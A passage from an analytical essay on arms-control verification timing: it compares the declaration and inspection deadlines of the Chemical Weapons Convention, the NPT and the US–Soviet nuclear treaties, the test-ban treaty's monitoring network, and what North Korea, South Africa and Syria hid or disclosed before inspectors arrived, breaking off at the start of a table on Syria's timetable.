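Suppose the state in the example deposits its instrument of accession to the NPT on the same day. South Sudan, which belonged to neither treaty in mid-2025, could do this.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Prohibitions bind the state | 31 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Inspection agreement in force | None needed | 1 July 2028 |
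| Initial declaration due | 2 March 2027 | 30 August 2028 |
| Days from deposit to declaration | 60 | 607 |
| Days from prohibition to declaration | 30 | 607 |

The chemical dates come from counting 30 days twice, leaving out the starting day each time. Tonga's dates confirm this method. For the nuclear date, eighteen months from 1 January 2027 end on 1 July 2028. The 30 days for the initial report then run from the end of July to 30 August.

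The state's nuclear report is due 547 days after its chemical declaration because the state has eighteen months to negotiate a safeguards agreement and bring it into force. The state has 60 days from deposit to make the chemical declaration, and 60 days to send the nuclear report once the safeguards agreement enters into force on 1 July 2028. By then, every declared Schedule 2 plant in the state should have had its first inspection, and the facility agreements that follow those inspections should be complete.

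A state may act before these deadlines under either treaty. The comparison also makes the chemical convention look better than it is in one respect, because the convention requires a declaration within 60 days but cannot ensure its quality. A government that has just begun to survey its chemical firms may file a poor one.

### The American delay

Many of the founding members missed the deadline of 29 May 1997. The most important was the United States, which had one of the world's largest chemical industries. It declared its weapons in 1997, and inspectors visited its stockpiles that summer, but its industry declaration came almost three years late.

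The United States' delay began with its rush to join the convention. The Senate consented to ratification on 24 April 1997, and the government deposited its instrument the next day, four days before the convention took effect. Unlike Australia, the United States had no law that could make private companies report what they produced. Congress then combined the bill for such a law with sanctions on suppliers of Iran's missile programme, and President Clinton vetoed the package in June 1998. Congress passed the law in October 1998, about seventeen months after the declaration was due.

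Roughly half of the delay came after the law had passed. Companies did not have to report until the Commerce Department issued its regulations on 30 December 1999, which gave them 90 days to respond. The government sent the industry declaration to the OPCW in the spring of 2000, and inspections of American plants began in May.

The declaration arrived around the start of the fourth year, so American industry went through the entire phase-in without an inspection. Other governments complained that inspectors were visiting their companies while American competitors were exempt. The 1998 law caused further resentment because it lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country, neither of which the convention allows.

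A gap in one member's figures also weakens the checks on others. States report how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they import from and export to each country, so the OPCW can compare the seller's figures with the buyer's. For three years the OPCW had no American figures to compare with those of America's trading partners. Tanzman and Kellman warned that if many states filed late or inaccurately, evidence of a serious violation could be "lost in the noise" of minor lapses.

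### Declaring without a law

The United States waited for a law before it declared, but many states have declared before they had one. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counted 193 members at the end of July 2025, of which 166 had reported a national law to carry out the convention. Only 130 had a law that covered all the basic measures, such as controls on listed chemicals and penalties for breaking the ban. The 27 members outside the 166 had no law or had not reported one, and only nine of them answered the OPCW's request that year for an update.

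Yet all but one of the 193 had made their initial declaration under Article VI. Some governments must therefore have told the OPCW what their industry was doing without a law requiring companies to report it. Many of the 27 probably have no industry worth declaring, and for them the lack of such a law may do little harm. But a 30-day deadline pushes a state to file what it knows at the time, and the OPCW cannot easily tell from the declaration whether the state had any way of finding out more. The American declaration was very late, but it was based on reports that companies were legally required to make.

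### Thirty years of reminders

Tonga was the exception. Its initial declaration was due on 28 July 2003. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) for 2024 named Tonga as the only member that still owed one under Article VI. The next edition (2025), covering January to May 2025, found no change, which made the declaration almost 22 years late. Tonga is a small island state with little chemical industry, and nobody seems to regard it as a threat.

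Members with relevant industry must also file an annual declaration of their activities within 90 days of the end of each year. In November 2007 the Executive Council asked all members to file on time and to warn the OPCW if they expected difficulties. Since then OPCW staff have sent reminders, raised the subject at regional meetings and training courses, and offered help to governments that struggle to collect the data.

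The Council's request in its 2007 decision evidently did little by itself to reduce late filing. An average of 36 states filed late in the five rounds before the decision and 40 in the six rounds after it. The number then fell to 22 for the declarations on 2013 and to eight for those on 2018, before the pandemic pushed it back up to 28. Years of training and reminders may have helped reduce late filing.

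The OPCW's published rates also slightly overstate punctuality. The organisation counts a state as on time if any part of its declaration arrives by the deadline, and early counts leave out the states that file latest. At the end of May 2025, the OPCW put the on-time share for 2024 at 83 per cent, or 69 states out of 83. By March 2026, 90 states had declared activities for 2024, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), which lowers the share to 77 per cent. Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, one day short of a year late. For 2025, 66 states with activities to declare met the deadline.

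Most of the delays are short, and rich states are late too. Belgium missed the March 2025 deadline by one day, Ireland by two and Singapore by four. A few days' delay in an annual return does little damage to verification. A missing return is a bigger problem because a state with nothing to report that year need not file, so the OPCW cannot tell whether a return was due. In early 2025 it had to ask eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but sent nothing for 2024 whether the activities had ended or they had failed to file.

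### Remedies

A state that misses the 30-day deadline faces no automatic penalty, but the convention gives the OPCW more ways to respond than the NPT gives the IAEA. The Executive Council can raise the matter with the state and ask it to comply by a set date. If it does not, Article XII allows the Conference of all the members to restrict or suspend its rights. In grave cases, the Conference or the Council can take the matter to the United Nations. These powers apply even to a state that has declared nothing, because they come from the convention and not from a later agreement.

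Under Article IX, a member government with doubts about another can also ask the Council to obtain an explanation, which is due within ten days. In March 2026, according to the OPCW, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used this procedure to request clarification from Russia, and the Council's chair forwarded the request the same day. An earlier request concerned Sudan. Both requests came up under the Council's agenda item on the use of chemical weapons, and neither was about a late declaration.

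Filing declarations late could indirectly expose a state to a challenge inspection. Tanzman and Kellman argue that a good record of declarations can help a state answer suspicions before anyone requests an inspection, while missing or inconsistent declarations might prompt a request. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, which weakens the threat.

The Conference imposed the strongest sanction so far in 2021, when it suspended Syria's rights after findings that Syria had used chemical weapons and failed to declare its whole programme. In July 2026 the Executive Council adopted a decision on restoring those rights, with 66 co-sponsors, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). No state is known to have lost rights merely for declaring late. The United States kept its seat on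 the Council throughout its three-year delay, and the OPCW says it plans to keep working with Tonga. Under Article VIII, however, a member that falls two full years behind with its contributions loses its vote.

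## Treaties that fix the day of the first inspection or build the inspectorate beforehand

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a firm date for a new member's declaration, but requires only that inspectors visit its weapons stores "promptly" afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, fixed the first day of inspections in their nuclear treaties from 1987 onwards. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires its monitoring system to be ready by the time the ban takes effect. A few governments have also let inspectors in before ratifying a treaty.

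### Inspectors on day 30

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Under the text published by the Reagan Library (1987), each side had 30 days from entry into force to update its data on missiles and sites. Baseline inspections could start on day 30 and had to end by day 90. The two governments had no inspection agreement left to negotiate, so neither could delay inspections by dragging out talks.

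START I and New START, which limited long-range missiles and bombers, used the same method. In the table, day 0 is the day each treaty entered into force.

| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 8 December 1987 | 31 July 1991 | 8 April 2010 |
| Day 0 | 1 June 1988 | 5 December 1994 | 5 February 2011 |
| Full data due | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 45 |
| Baseline inspections | Days 30 to 90 | Days 85 to 205 | None, but ordinary inspections from day 60 |
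| Baseline carried out | 130 Soviet sites and 31 American | 73 inspections in former Soviet states and 36 in the United States | None |

Both sides kept to the INF dates. On 1 July 1988 an American team inspected a missile base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus. That evening 72 Soviet inspectors landed in California, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Twenty-two of them were going to Utah to set up permanent monitoring at the gates of a rocket plant. The other 50 split into five teams, inspected five sites and were back at their arrival base 24 hours after the inspections began. By 29 August American inspectors had been to every declared Soviet site, averaging more than two a day. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the number of Soviet sites as 133 instead of 130.

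START I had a slower schedule. The State Department's *Protocol on Notifications* required full data within 30 days. Baseline inspections were originally due to run from day 45 to day 165, but the parties later used the treaty's joint commission to delay the whole period by 40 days, as the amended text in the State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* records. The parties to a treaty can therefore change even a fixed date if they agree to. The delay mattered less than it might have, because American monitors had been at the gates of missile factories in Russia and Ukraine since day 38.

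The START I baseline inspections ran from 1 March to 28 June 1995. Willford (1997), in *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*, reports that the United States and Russia postponed one inspection because the site was near the fighting in Chechnya. The parties completed all the others on time.

New START gave both sides the right to inspect from 6 April 2011. It had no separate baseline inspections because, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the United States already had baseline data on Russian facilities from inspections under START I. Those data were at least sixteen months old by then, because START I had expired in December 2009 and the two countries had had no right to inspect each other's strategic forces since.

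### What made the dates workable

A memorandum attached to the INF Treaty listed each side's missiles and launchers, and their locations, as of 1 November 1987. The two sides therefore had each other's initial declarations at signature, nearly six months before the treaty took effect, and only had to update them within 30 days after that. Each government had also spent years photographing the other's bases from space, so it could compare the list with its own intelligence. In May 2010, nine months before New START took effect, the United States and Russia exchanged lists and diagrams of the sites open to inspection, according to Defence IQ.

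Most of the sites were military bases and depots, so neither government had to wait for a law requiring private firms to report what they held. The missiles were also large and easy to recognise. Under the INF inspection rules, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors at a declared site could enter any structure big enough to hold a banned item. They could measure and weigh what they found, but only their hosts could take photographs.

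The rules also covered visas and approvals, which can delay a first inspection. Under the INF Treaty, each side named its inspectors by day 1, and the other had 20 days to respond and 30 to issue visas. START I allowed a government to reject an inspector only if that person was under indictment in its territory, had a criminal conviction or had previously been expelled. Because many of the INF missiles were in Western Europe, five American allies had to agree to Soviet inspections on their soil. They signed a separate agreement three days after the treaty, as *Agreement regarding Inspections* (2017) notes.

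The parties left some specific inspection procedures for the treaty's joint commission to work out in its first meetings, and the State Department counted 16 amendments to the procedures by 2001. The early inspections still went ahead. A treaty that fixes the first day of inspections needs enough rules to let inspectors into the sites, and its members can settle the rest later.

The United States had no inspectorate when it signed the INF Treaty. President Reagan ordered the creation of one on 15 January 1988, and its first 40 staff started work on 8 February. They recruited Russian speakers, trained 20 teams and held mock inspections at American bases. The first real inspection came less than five months after they started and 206 days after signature. The 30-day gap between entry into force and the first inspection thus depended on nearly six months of preparation after signature.

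Some START I checks were completed nearly three years before the treaty entered into force. Under a side agreement, each country showed the other its missiles and bombers so that inspectors could confirm their dimensions and learn to tell the types apart. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* gives the deadline for these exhibitions as 240 days after signature. They ran from September 1991 to February 1992.

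Each side relied on satellites and other intelligence, which could miss things, to judge whether the other's list was complete. In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had Soviet SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty banned. The Soviet Union had never declared these missiles and said it had transferred them before signing the treaty. The inspectors had met every deadline and visited every listed site without finding them.

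### From two parties to five

The collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 tested whether these arrangements could work with more members. The United States recognised twelve successor states as parties to the INF Treaty. Six had sites to inspect, and four of them (Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan) continued to take part. According to a State Department statement published by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), these four divided the inspections of American sites among themselves. The new states were unusually easy to bring in because the Soviet Union had already declared what was on their territory.

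START I was harder to bring into force because the same four states had inherited long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty could not take effect until all of them had ratified it and Ukraine had joined the NPT. All five parties exchanged their instruments on 5 December 1994, so day 0 was the same for all of them. But that was more than three years after signature, and the treaty's limits bound nobody until then. Waiting for the last state shortened the verification gap only on paper, because it delayed the limits as well.

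None of the three treaties is still in force. INF inspections ended in May 2001, as planned, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The United States had withdrawn over a Russian cruise missile. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach for refusing to resume them, and Russia suspended its participation the next month, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. The treaty expired in February 2026. Fixing the first day of inspections worked in all three cases, but it could not ensure that inspections continued.

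### The test-ban treaty's readiness rule

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. Article IV.1 provides for verification through a worldwide monitoring network, consultation between governments, on-site inspections and confidence-building measures such as advance notice of large mining blasts. It requires this system to be able to verify compliance when the treaty enters into force. The inspectorate therefore has to prepare before members are bound, which the NPT never required of the IAEA.

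Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it, whether or not the network is finished. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States have never ratified, and Russia withdrew its 2000 ratification in 2023. The readiness rule gave a preparatory commission in Vienna a reason to start building the network at once, and the commission has had thirty years to do so because the treaty is still not in force.

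The plan is for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, 337 facilities in all. Seismic stations record tremors in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound waves in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect low-frequency waves in the air. The remaining stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and half of them are also due to measure radioactive gases. By 2025 the commission had certified just over 300 of the 337 facilities. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which analyses them and passes the results to the states that have signed.

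The network recorded all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, although North Korea has never signed the treaty. Because seismic waves cross borders, stations in other countries can monitor a state before it joins, so its accession need not leave a gap in seismic monitoring.

On-site inspections cannot take place until the treaty is in force. A member could then request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. At least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council would have to approve the request within four days of its being made, and the first inspectors would have to arrive within six. At present the Council does not exist and no state has a duty to admit inspectors. The commission has drafted procedures, bought equipment and trained inspectors, and it rehearsed inspections in large field exercises that Kazakhstan agreed to host in 2008 and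 Jordan in 2014.

This matters most for very small explosions, which the network may miss or be unable to tell apart from earthquakes and mining blasts. In 2020 the US State Department raised concerns about activity at China's Lop Nur test site and accused Russia of conducting experiments that released nuclear energy, but no government could use the treaty to send inspectors to either country.

Even the monitoring network depends on voluntary cooperation for now, because the treaty would make sending data a legal duty only once it is in force. In August 2019, shortly after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile range on the White Sea, several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data. When asked about this, a Russian official said that transmission was voluntary. The damage to monitoring was limited because stations elsewhere still provided data and the commission's own stations had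 already recorded the blast.

A readiness rule therefore works best for anything that inspectors can detect from outside the country. A small chemical plant, or a workshop that makes centrifuges for enriching uranium, gives off no signal that a distant station could pick up. For such sites, an inspectorate can recruit staff and buy equipment in advance, but it still has to wait for access.

Building an inspectorate early also costs money for as long as the treaty is delayed. The commission spends well over $100 million a year, and governments have kept paying partly because its data have other uses, including tsunami warnings. An inspectorate with nothing useful to do before entry into force might find it harder to keep its budget.

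### Inspections before ratification

A state can also agree to follow a treaty before it is in force, which is known as provisional application under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention. This is useful when governments have settled the text but a parliament has yet to approve it.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe shows that fixing the start date for inspections can work with many parties. The treaty limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons, and had about 30 parties by 1992. Some of the Soviet successor states had not ratified it by that summer, so the parties agreed to apply it provisionally from 17 July. A 120-day baseline period began the same day, and American inspectors visited their first site, in Russia, two days later. When the treaty formally entered into force on 9 November, 115 of the 120 days had passed.

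Willford counts 44 inspections by American teams in that period, and 23 inspections of American bases in Europe. The American teams were ready on the start date because they had carried out about 100 mock inspections over the previous year. This case is also the best evidence that a fixed start date can work with more than two parties. It worked for about 30, although they all started together and had already agreed on the inspection rules.

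Iran's use of the Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives the IAEA wider access to look for undeclared activity, went less well. Iran had had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force since 1974, but in 2002 and 2003 it came under pressure over undeclared nuclear work. In November 2003 it promised to act as if the protocol were in force, and it signed the text on 18 December. This gave inspectors wider access without waiting for the Iranian parliament to approve the protocol. In February 2006 the IAEA's Board voted to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council, and within days Iran ended the arrangement, which had lasted 27 months.

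Iran accepted the protocol again as part of its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. This time it formally notified the IAEA that it would apply the protocol provisionally from 16 January 2016. Under the deal, it was to seek ratification by October 2023. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020 the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering the government to stop the extra inspections unless sanctions were eased. Iran gave the IAEA notice on 15 February 2021 and stopped applying the protocol on 23 February.

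In 2020, while the arrangement still applied, the IAEA used the protocol to request access to two places that Iran had not declared as nuclear sites. Iran refused for months, then let inspectors in that August and September. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Iran has never explained to the IAEA's satisfaction. Without the protocol, the agency would have found it much harder to get into either place.

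However, Iran could end the arrangement with eight days' notice, whereas a state that wants to leave the NPT must give three months' notice and state its reasons. When it did, Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement remained in force, so inspections of declared nuclear material continued, but the IAEA lost the protocol's short-notice access to other places. Iran stopped other monitoring under the nuclear deal at the same time, so the IAEA also lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and could not recover that record by resuming inspections later.

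Ratification would not have guaranteed access either, as Russia's refusal of New START inspections shows, but it would have made refusing access a breach of a binding treaty. The United States could declare Russia in breach of New START, while Iran could say that it had stopped a voluntary measure. Iran first stopped in response to the Board's decision to report it, which suggests that a state can also use an arrangement it is free to end as a bargaining chip against the inspectorate.

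### A state that joins years later

A late joiner has one advantage over a founding member: the inspectorate already has trained staff, equipment and standard procedures, and it usually has to absorb only one new state at a time. The American agency, by contrast, had to prepare for 130 sites at once in 1988. A treaty that already contains its inspection rules could schedule each new member's first inspection a fixed number of days after the treaty enters into force for that state.

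The site list is the harder part, because the INF parties exchanged theirs at signature, but a state that accedes in a single step may have told nobody what it holds. A treaty could require the state to submit its list with its instrument of accession, so that inspectors could plan their visits before the prohibitions took effect. This would suit a government that owns all the relevant sites, but one that has to collect the information from private companies might join later or submit a poor list. Most treaty members also lack the satellites that the two superpowers used to check each other's lists.

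The superpowers could also enforce the dates by reciprocity. If one had turned inspectors away in July 1988, the other could have done the same the next day. That threat means little to a small state with no inspectors, or to one that joined reluctantly and does not care about inspecting others. A treaty with many members needs another penalty instead, such as the loss of voting rights or trade.

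Provisional application would do little for a late joiner to the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the convention enters into force for that state only 30 days after deposit. It could do far more under a treaty like the NPT, whose new members are bound at once but may take eighteen months to conclude an inspection agreement. Such a treaty could apply a standard inspection agreement provisionally from the day a state joins until the state's own agreement enters into force. Iran's arrangement was easy to end because it was voluntary, but if the treaty required provisional application, a government that turned inspectors away would be in breach from the first day.

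## What states hid or disclosed before inspectors arrived: North Korea, South Africa and Syria

An early date for the first inspection is worth insisting on only if inspectors who arrive sooner learn more. Three states that joined a treaty with a weapons programme to hide or give up offer a rough test. Inspectors reached North Korea after more than six years, South Africa after about four months and Syria after 17 days. South Africa's declaration was the most reliable, so the length of the verification gap did not decide the outcome. Syria left out so much that inspectors were still looking for the rest twelve years later.

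### North Korea: two deadlines missed

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, when it had almost finished a reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. An American satellite had photographed the foundations in 1980. The Brookings book chapter *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004) says that North Korea built the reactor from declassified British plans and joined the treaty because the Soviet Union promised it four power stations. The Soviet Union never supplied them. The Yongbyon reactor started up in 1986, and each full load of its fuel could yield about 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about five warheads.

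IAEA inspectors already had some access to North Korea. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) notes that a 1977 agreement covered a small research reactor and one other research facility. The agreement gave inspectors no right to visit the new reactor.

North Korea's eighteen months to bring a comprehensive agreement into force ended on 12 June 1987. According to Brookings, the IAEA had sent it the wrong form of agreement, by some accounts the older text used for individual facilities. No official in North Korea, the IAEA or the United States read the draft closely enough to notice the mistake until near the end of the eighteen months, when North Korea rejected the draft as a violation of its sovereignty.

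The IAEA sent the correct text and gave North Korea another eighteen months. Nobody objected, according to History News Network's *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2006). Nothing in the NPT allows the IAEA to extend the deadline, but governments had little reason to object because the agency had caused part of the delay. North Korea also missed the new deadline, in December 1988.

North Korea then attached conditions to its signature. According to SSPC, an Indian research group, North Korea offered in July 1990 to sign if the United States promised not to attack it with nuclear weapons and withdrew those it kept in South Korea. It also wanted direct talks with Washington. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, notes that other governments criticised the delay at the NPT's 1990 review conference and at IAEA meetings, but this had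 no effect.

By early 1992 North Korea had much of what it wanted. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of American ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons worldwide, and in December South Korea's president declared that there were no nuclear weapons in his country. The United States and South Korea then cancelled their large annual exercise for 1992, and a senior American official met a North Korean official in New York. North Korea signed the safeguards agreement on 30 January 1992. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported the next day that North Korea's parliament still had to ratify it. The agreement entered into force on 10 April, almost five years late.

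According to Brookings, Reginald Bartholomew, an under secretary of state, had argued in July 1991 that if the United States rewarded North Korea merely for keeping its existing promises, the NPT might as well be discarded. Bush had other reasons to withdraw the weapons, chiefly the collapse of Soviet power, so it would be wrong to call the withdrawal a reward. But the exercise and the meeting were explicitly tied to the signature, so North Korea did get something in return for meeting an overdue obligation.

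Meanwhile, around 1987, North Korea began building a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon to dissolve used reactor fuel and extract the plutonium. The building was about as long as two football fields and six storeys high, yet some American analysts thought it might make synthetic fibre. The reactor shut down in 1989, and American intelligence believed the shutdown was long enough for its operators to replace much of the fuel. North Korea also started building two much larger reactors and extracted at least one batch of plutonium. The NPT permits all of these activities under inspection, but North Korea carried them out without inspection.

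### Ninety grams of plutonium

After the agreement entered into force, North Korea sent its initial report on 4 May 1992, almost four weeks before the deadline, and inspections began that month. Fischer says the report contained surprises, because the IAEA had officially known only about the two small research facilities. North Korea listed the Yongbyon reactor, a fuel factory, the reprocessing plant and the two larger reactors. One of the larger reactors, due for completion in 1995, could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year.

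North Korea also showed inspectors about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. It said this was all it had ever extracted from the reactor's fuel, in a single operation in 1990 using damaged fuel rods.

Inspectors could test that story because plutonium's composition depends on how and when it was produced. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more the mix of plutonium isotopes changes. One of those isotopes decays steadily into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount in a sample indicates how long ago the plutonium was extracted. The liquid waste from the same operation should contain traces of plutonium with the same isotope mix.

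The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that inconsistencies began to appear in July 1992. The plutonium in the samples did not match the history that North Korea had given for the fuel, nor did it match the waste. The IAEA concluded that there had been several operations over a longer period than North Korea had declared. It therefore knew that there was more plutonium than declared, but could not say whether the difference was a few grams or several kilograms, which could have been enough for a bomb.

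The missing waste could have helped settle the amount. In September 1992 North Korea allowed brief visits to two places that the IAEA suspected were linked to waste. One was unrelated to the nuclear programme. At the other, inspectors saw a one-storey building under military control and later learned that it had another level below ground. The United States gave the agency satellite photographs of this building and of a second suspected waste store, which had been covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs.

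North Korea refused further access, saying that both places were military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. The agency replied that it had no interest in military secrets but that military sites were not exempt from inspection. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the director general, asked for a special inspection, which needed North Korea's agreement. Two weeks later he took the unusual step of showing the photographs to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The Board gave North Korea a month to comply.

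North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. In May the Council invited North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, but still refused to let inspectors into the two sites.

North Korea then destroyed the best remaining evidence by unloading the Yongbyon reactor in spring 1994. The IAEA wanted to set aside selected fuel rods, record where each had sat in the core, and measure them later to determine how long they had been in the reactor. Rods from the original core, which North Korea claimed was still in place, would have been there for up to eight years, while rods installed in 1989 would have been there for about five. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency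 and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), the agency offered three workable ways to preserve this information, and North Korea accepted none. By early June it had unloaded too much fuel for the information to be recovered, and the IAEA called the loss irreversible.

Inspectors could still reconstruct some of what happened while they were away. Between February 1993 and March 1994, cameras at the reprocessing plant stopped for certain periods and seals broke. When inspectors returned, they took samples and measured radiation at selected points. Their early results gave no sign that North Korea had reprocessed recently used fuel in that period. They had a reasonable chance of working out what had happened because the break was short, they knew the building well and they had earlier measurements for comparison, none of which was true for the years before 1992.

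A deal with the United States ended the immediate crisis in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its programme in return for two modern power reactors, but it did not have to admit inspectors to the waste stores until much of the reactor project was complete. Fischer reports that people expected this to take at least five to seven years. The deal collapsed before then, and North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2019* (2019) notes that North Korea carried out its sixth nuclear test in 2017 and that NPT members still disagree about whether the country has legally left the treaty. The IAEA has never been able to verify the report of May 1992.

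Inspections would have made cheating harder for North Korea, though it might have cheated anyway. If its agreement had entered into force on time, inspectors could have reached the reactor by late summer 1987, when it was in its second year of operation and construction of the reprocessing plant had barely begun. They could have installed seals and cameras before the 1989 shutdown, and the dispute over the original core would probably never have arisen. The NPT's eighteen-month deadline would have been short enough in this case, but the damage came because nobody enforced it in the years after it passed.

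### South Africa: bombs gone before the inspectors came

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and made the uranium core for a seventh. In November 1989 its government decided to stop, and in February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle the weapons before the country joined the NPT. According to the United Nations, South Africa joined on 10 July 1991 and its safeguards agreement followed on 16 September, 68 days later. South Africa submitted its initial report on 30 October, the last day allowed, and inspections started in November.

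Even this short gap was useful to a state with a weapons program to clear away. De Klerk later said that South Africa had dismantled the weapons before it joined. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) broadly supports this, but gives 6 September 1991 as the date by which Armscor, the state arms company, had returned all the bomb uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation. That was eight weeks after accession and ten days before the safeguards agreement. By the time the agreement took effect, Armscor had also decontaminated its bomb factory and handed over the equipment used to melt and cast the uranium.

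South Africa declared the uranium but did not mention the bombs. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the safeguards agreement required South Africa to account only for the nuclear material it had at that time, not to give a history of what it had done with that material. South African officials reportedly feared that an earlier admission would bring confrontational inspections like those then under way in Iraq.

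Other governments doubted that the declaration was complete. In September 1991 the IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to check, and in November Blix appointed a team of senior safeguards staff. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team concentrated on the enrichment plants because South Africa's reactors had been under older inspection agreements since they were built.

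An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of depleted uranium. It neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. Inspectors can therefore check the plant's books with a simple equation:

*Uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses*

Suppose a plant has taken in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing about 711 kilograms of uranium-235. According to its records, it has 99.55 tonnes of depleted uranium with 0.30 per cent uranium-235, or about 299 kilograms. If losses are negligible, the product should contain the remaining 412 kilograms, and a declaration of that amount would be consistent with the records.

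The check depends on an accurate measurement of the depleted uranium. If the depleted uranium actually contained 0.27 per cent uranium-235, the enriched product should have held another 30 kilograms of that isotope. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a first bomb. An error of 0.03 percentage points could therefore hide enough material for a bomb, or make an honest state appear to be hiding it.

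South African plant managers had carefully measured the valuable enriched uranium but had no formal system for checking measurements of the depleted uranium, which they considered almost worthless. When the team calculated the uranium balance for the pilot plant, which had made the uranium for the bombs, the two sides did not match. The figures for a larger commercial plant did not match either.

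The team therefore looked for other evidence of how much the pilot plant could have produced. South Africa first offered the plant's operating records, which the team considered insufficient. It then agreed to provide accounts, details of imports and electricity records going back to 1980. Enrichment uses a great deal of power, so running the plant at full output would have been hard to hide in the electricity figures. The records also showed when parts of the plant were out of service, including a break in production from August 1979 to July 1981.

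The inspectors were also lucky that many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, since a safeguards agreement obliges a state to keep records for only five years. The team checked a random selection and studied in detail the periods when production had changed. Inspectors also analysed many uranium samples. In September 1992, fourteen months after South Africa joined the NPT, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, although the apparent discrepancies remained.

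The South African authorities let the team visit everywhere it asked to go, including Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert. There, inspectors saw a corrugated metal shed with a large concrete ramp, took samples, and correctly reported no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had drilled two shafts at the site in the 1970s for a nuclear test, but never carried one out there. Despite its wide access, the team did not find out what the site was for.

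### After the disclosure

De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. Two members of the IAEA team happened to be in the country and visited some of the main weapons facilities the next day. Besides accounting for the uranium, the IAEA now had to establish that the programme was over, so it added nuclear weapons experts to the team.

The disclosure allowed inspectors to compare Armscor's records of the uranium it had received and returned with those of the Atomic Energy Corporation. They also examined the logbooks for individual weapons and matched the serial numbers in them against surviving components. They concluded from the audit that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for the weapons had been returned and was under safeguards when the agreement took effect.

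Further work on the pilot plant explained much of the earlier discrepancy. The team went through thousands more records, including technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant's process. In September 1993 the IAEA found it reasonable to conclude that the plant's possible output of highly enriched uranium was consistent with the declaration. By then it had carried out 22 inspection missions but had not yet resolved the figures for the commercial plant. The IAEA did not draw its broader conclusion about South Africa until around 2010.

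South Africa had destroyed most of the programme's classified documents by 23 March 1993, the day before de Klerk's speech and sixteen months after inspections began. Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices. These gaps mattered less because the government had kept the uranium and the production records, which inspectors needed most to rule out a hidden bomb.

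### Syria: a timetable in days

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of attack. On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, and the United States prepared to strike the Syrian government. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed instead on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria deposited its instrument of accession the same day and promised to apply the convention provisionally until it formally took effect for Syria on 14 October.

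Under the ordinary rule, Syria's declaration would have been due on 13 November, but the OPCW's Executive Council set a much faster timetable on 27 September. The UN Security Council made that timetable binding the same night.

| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
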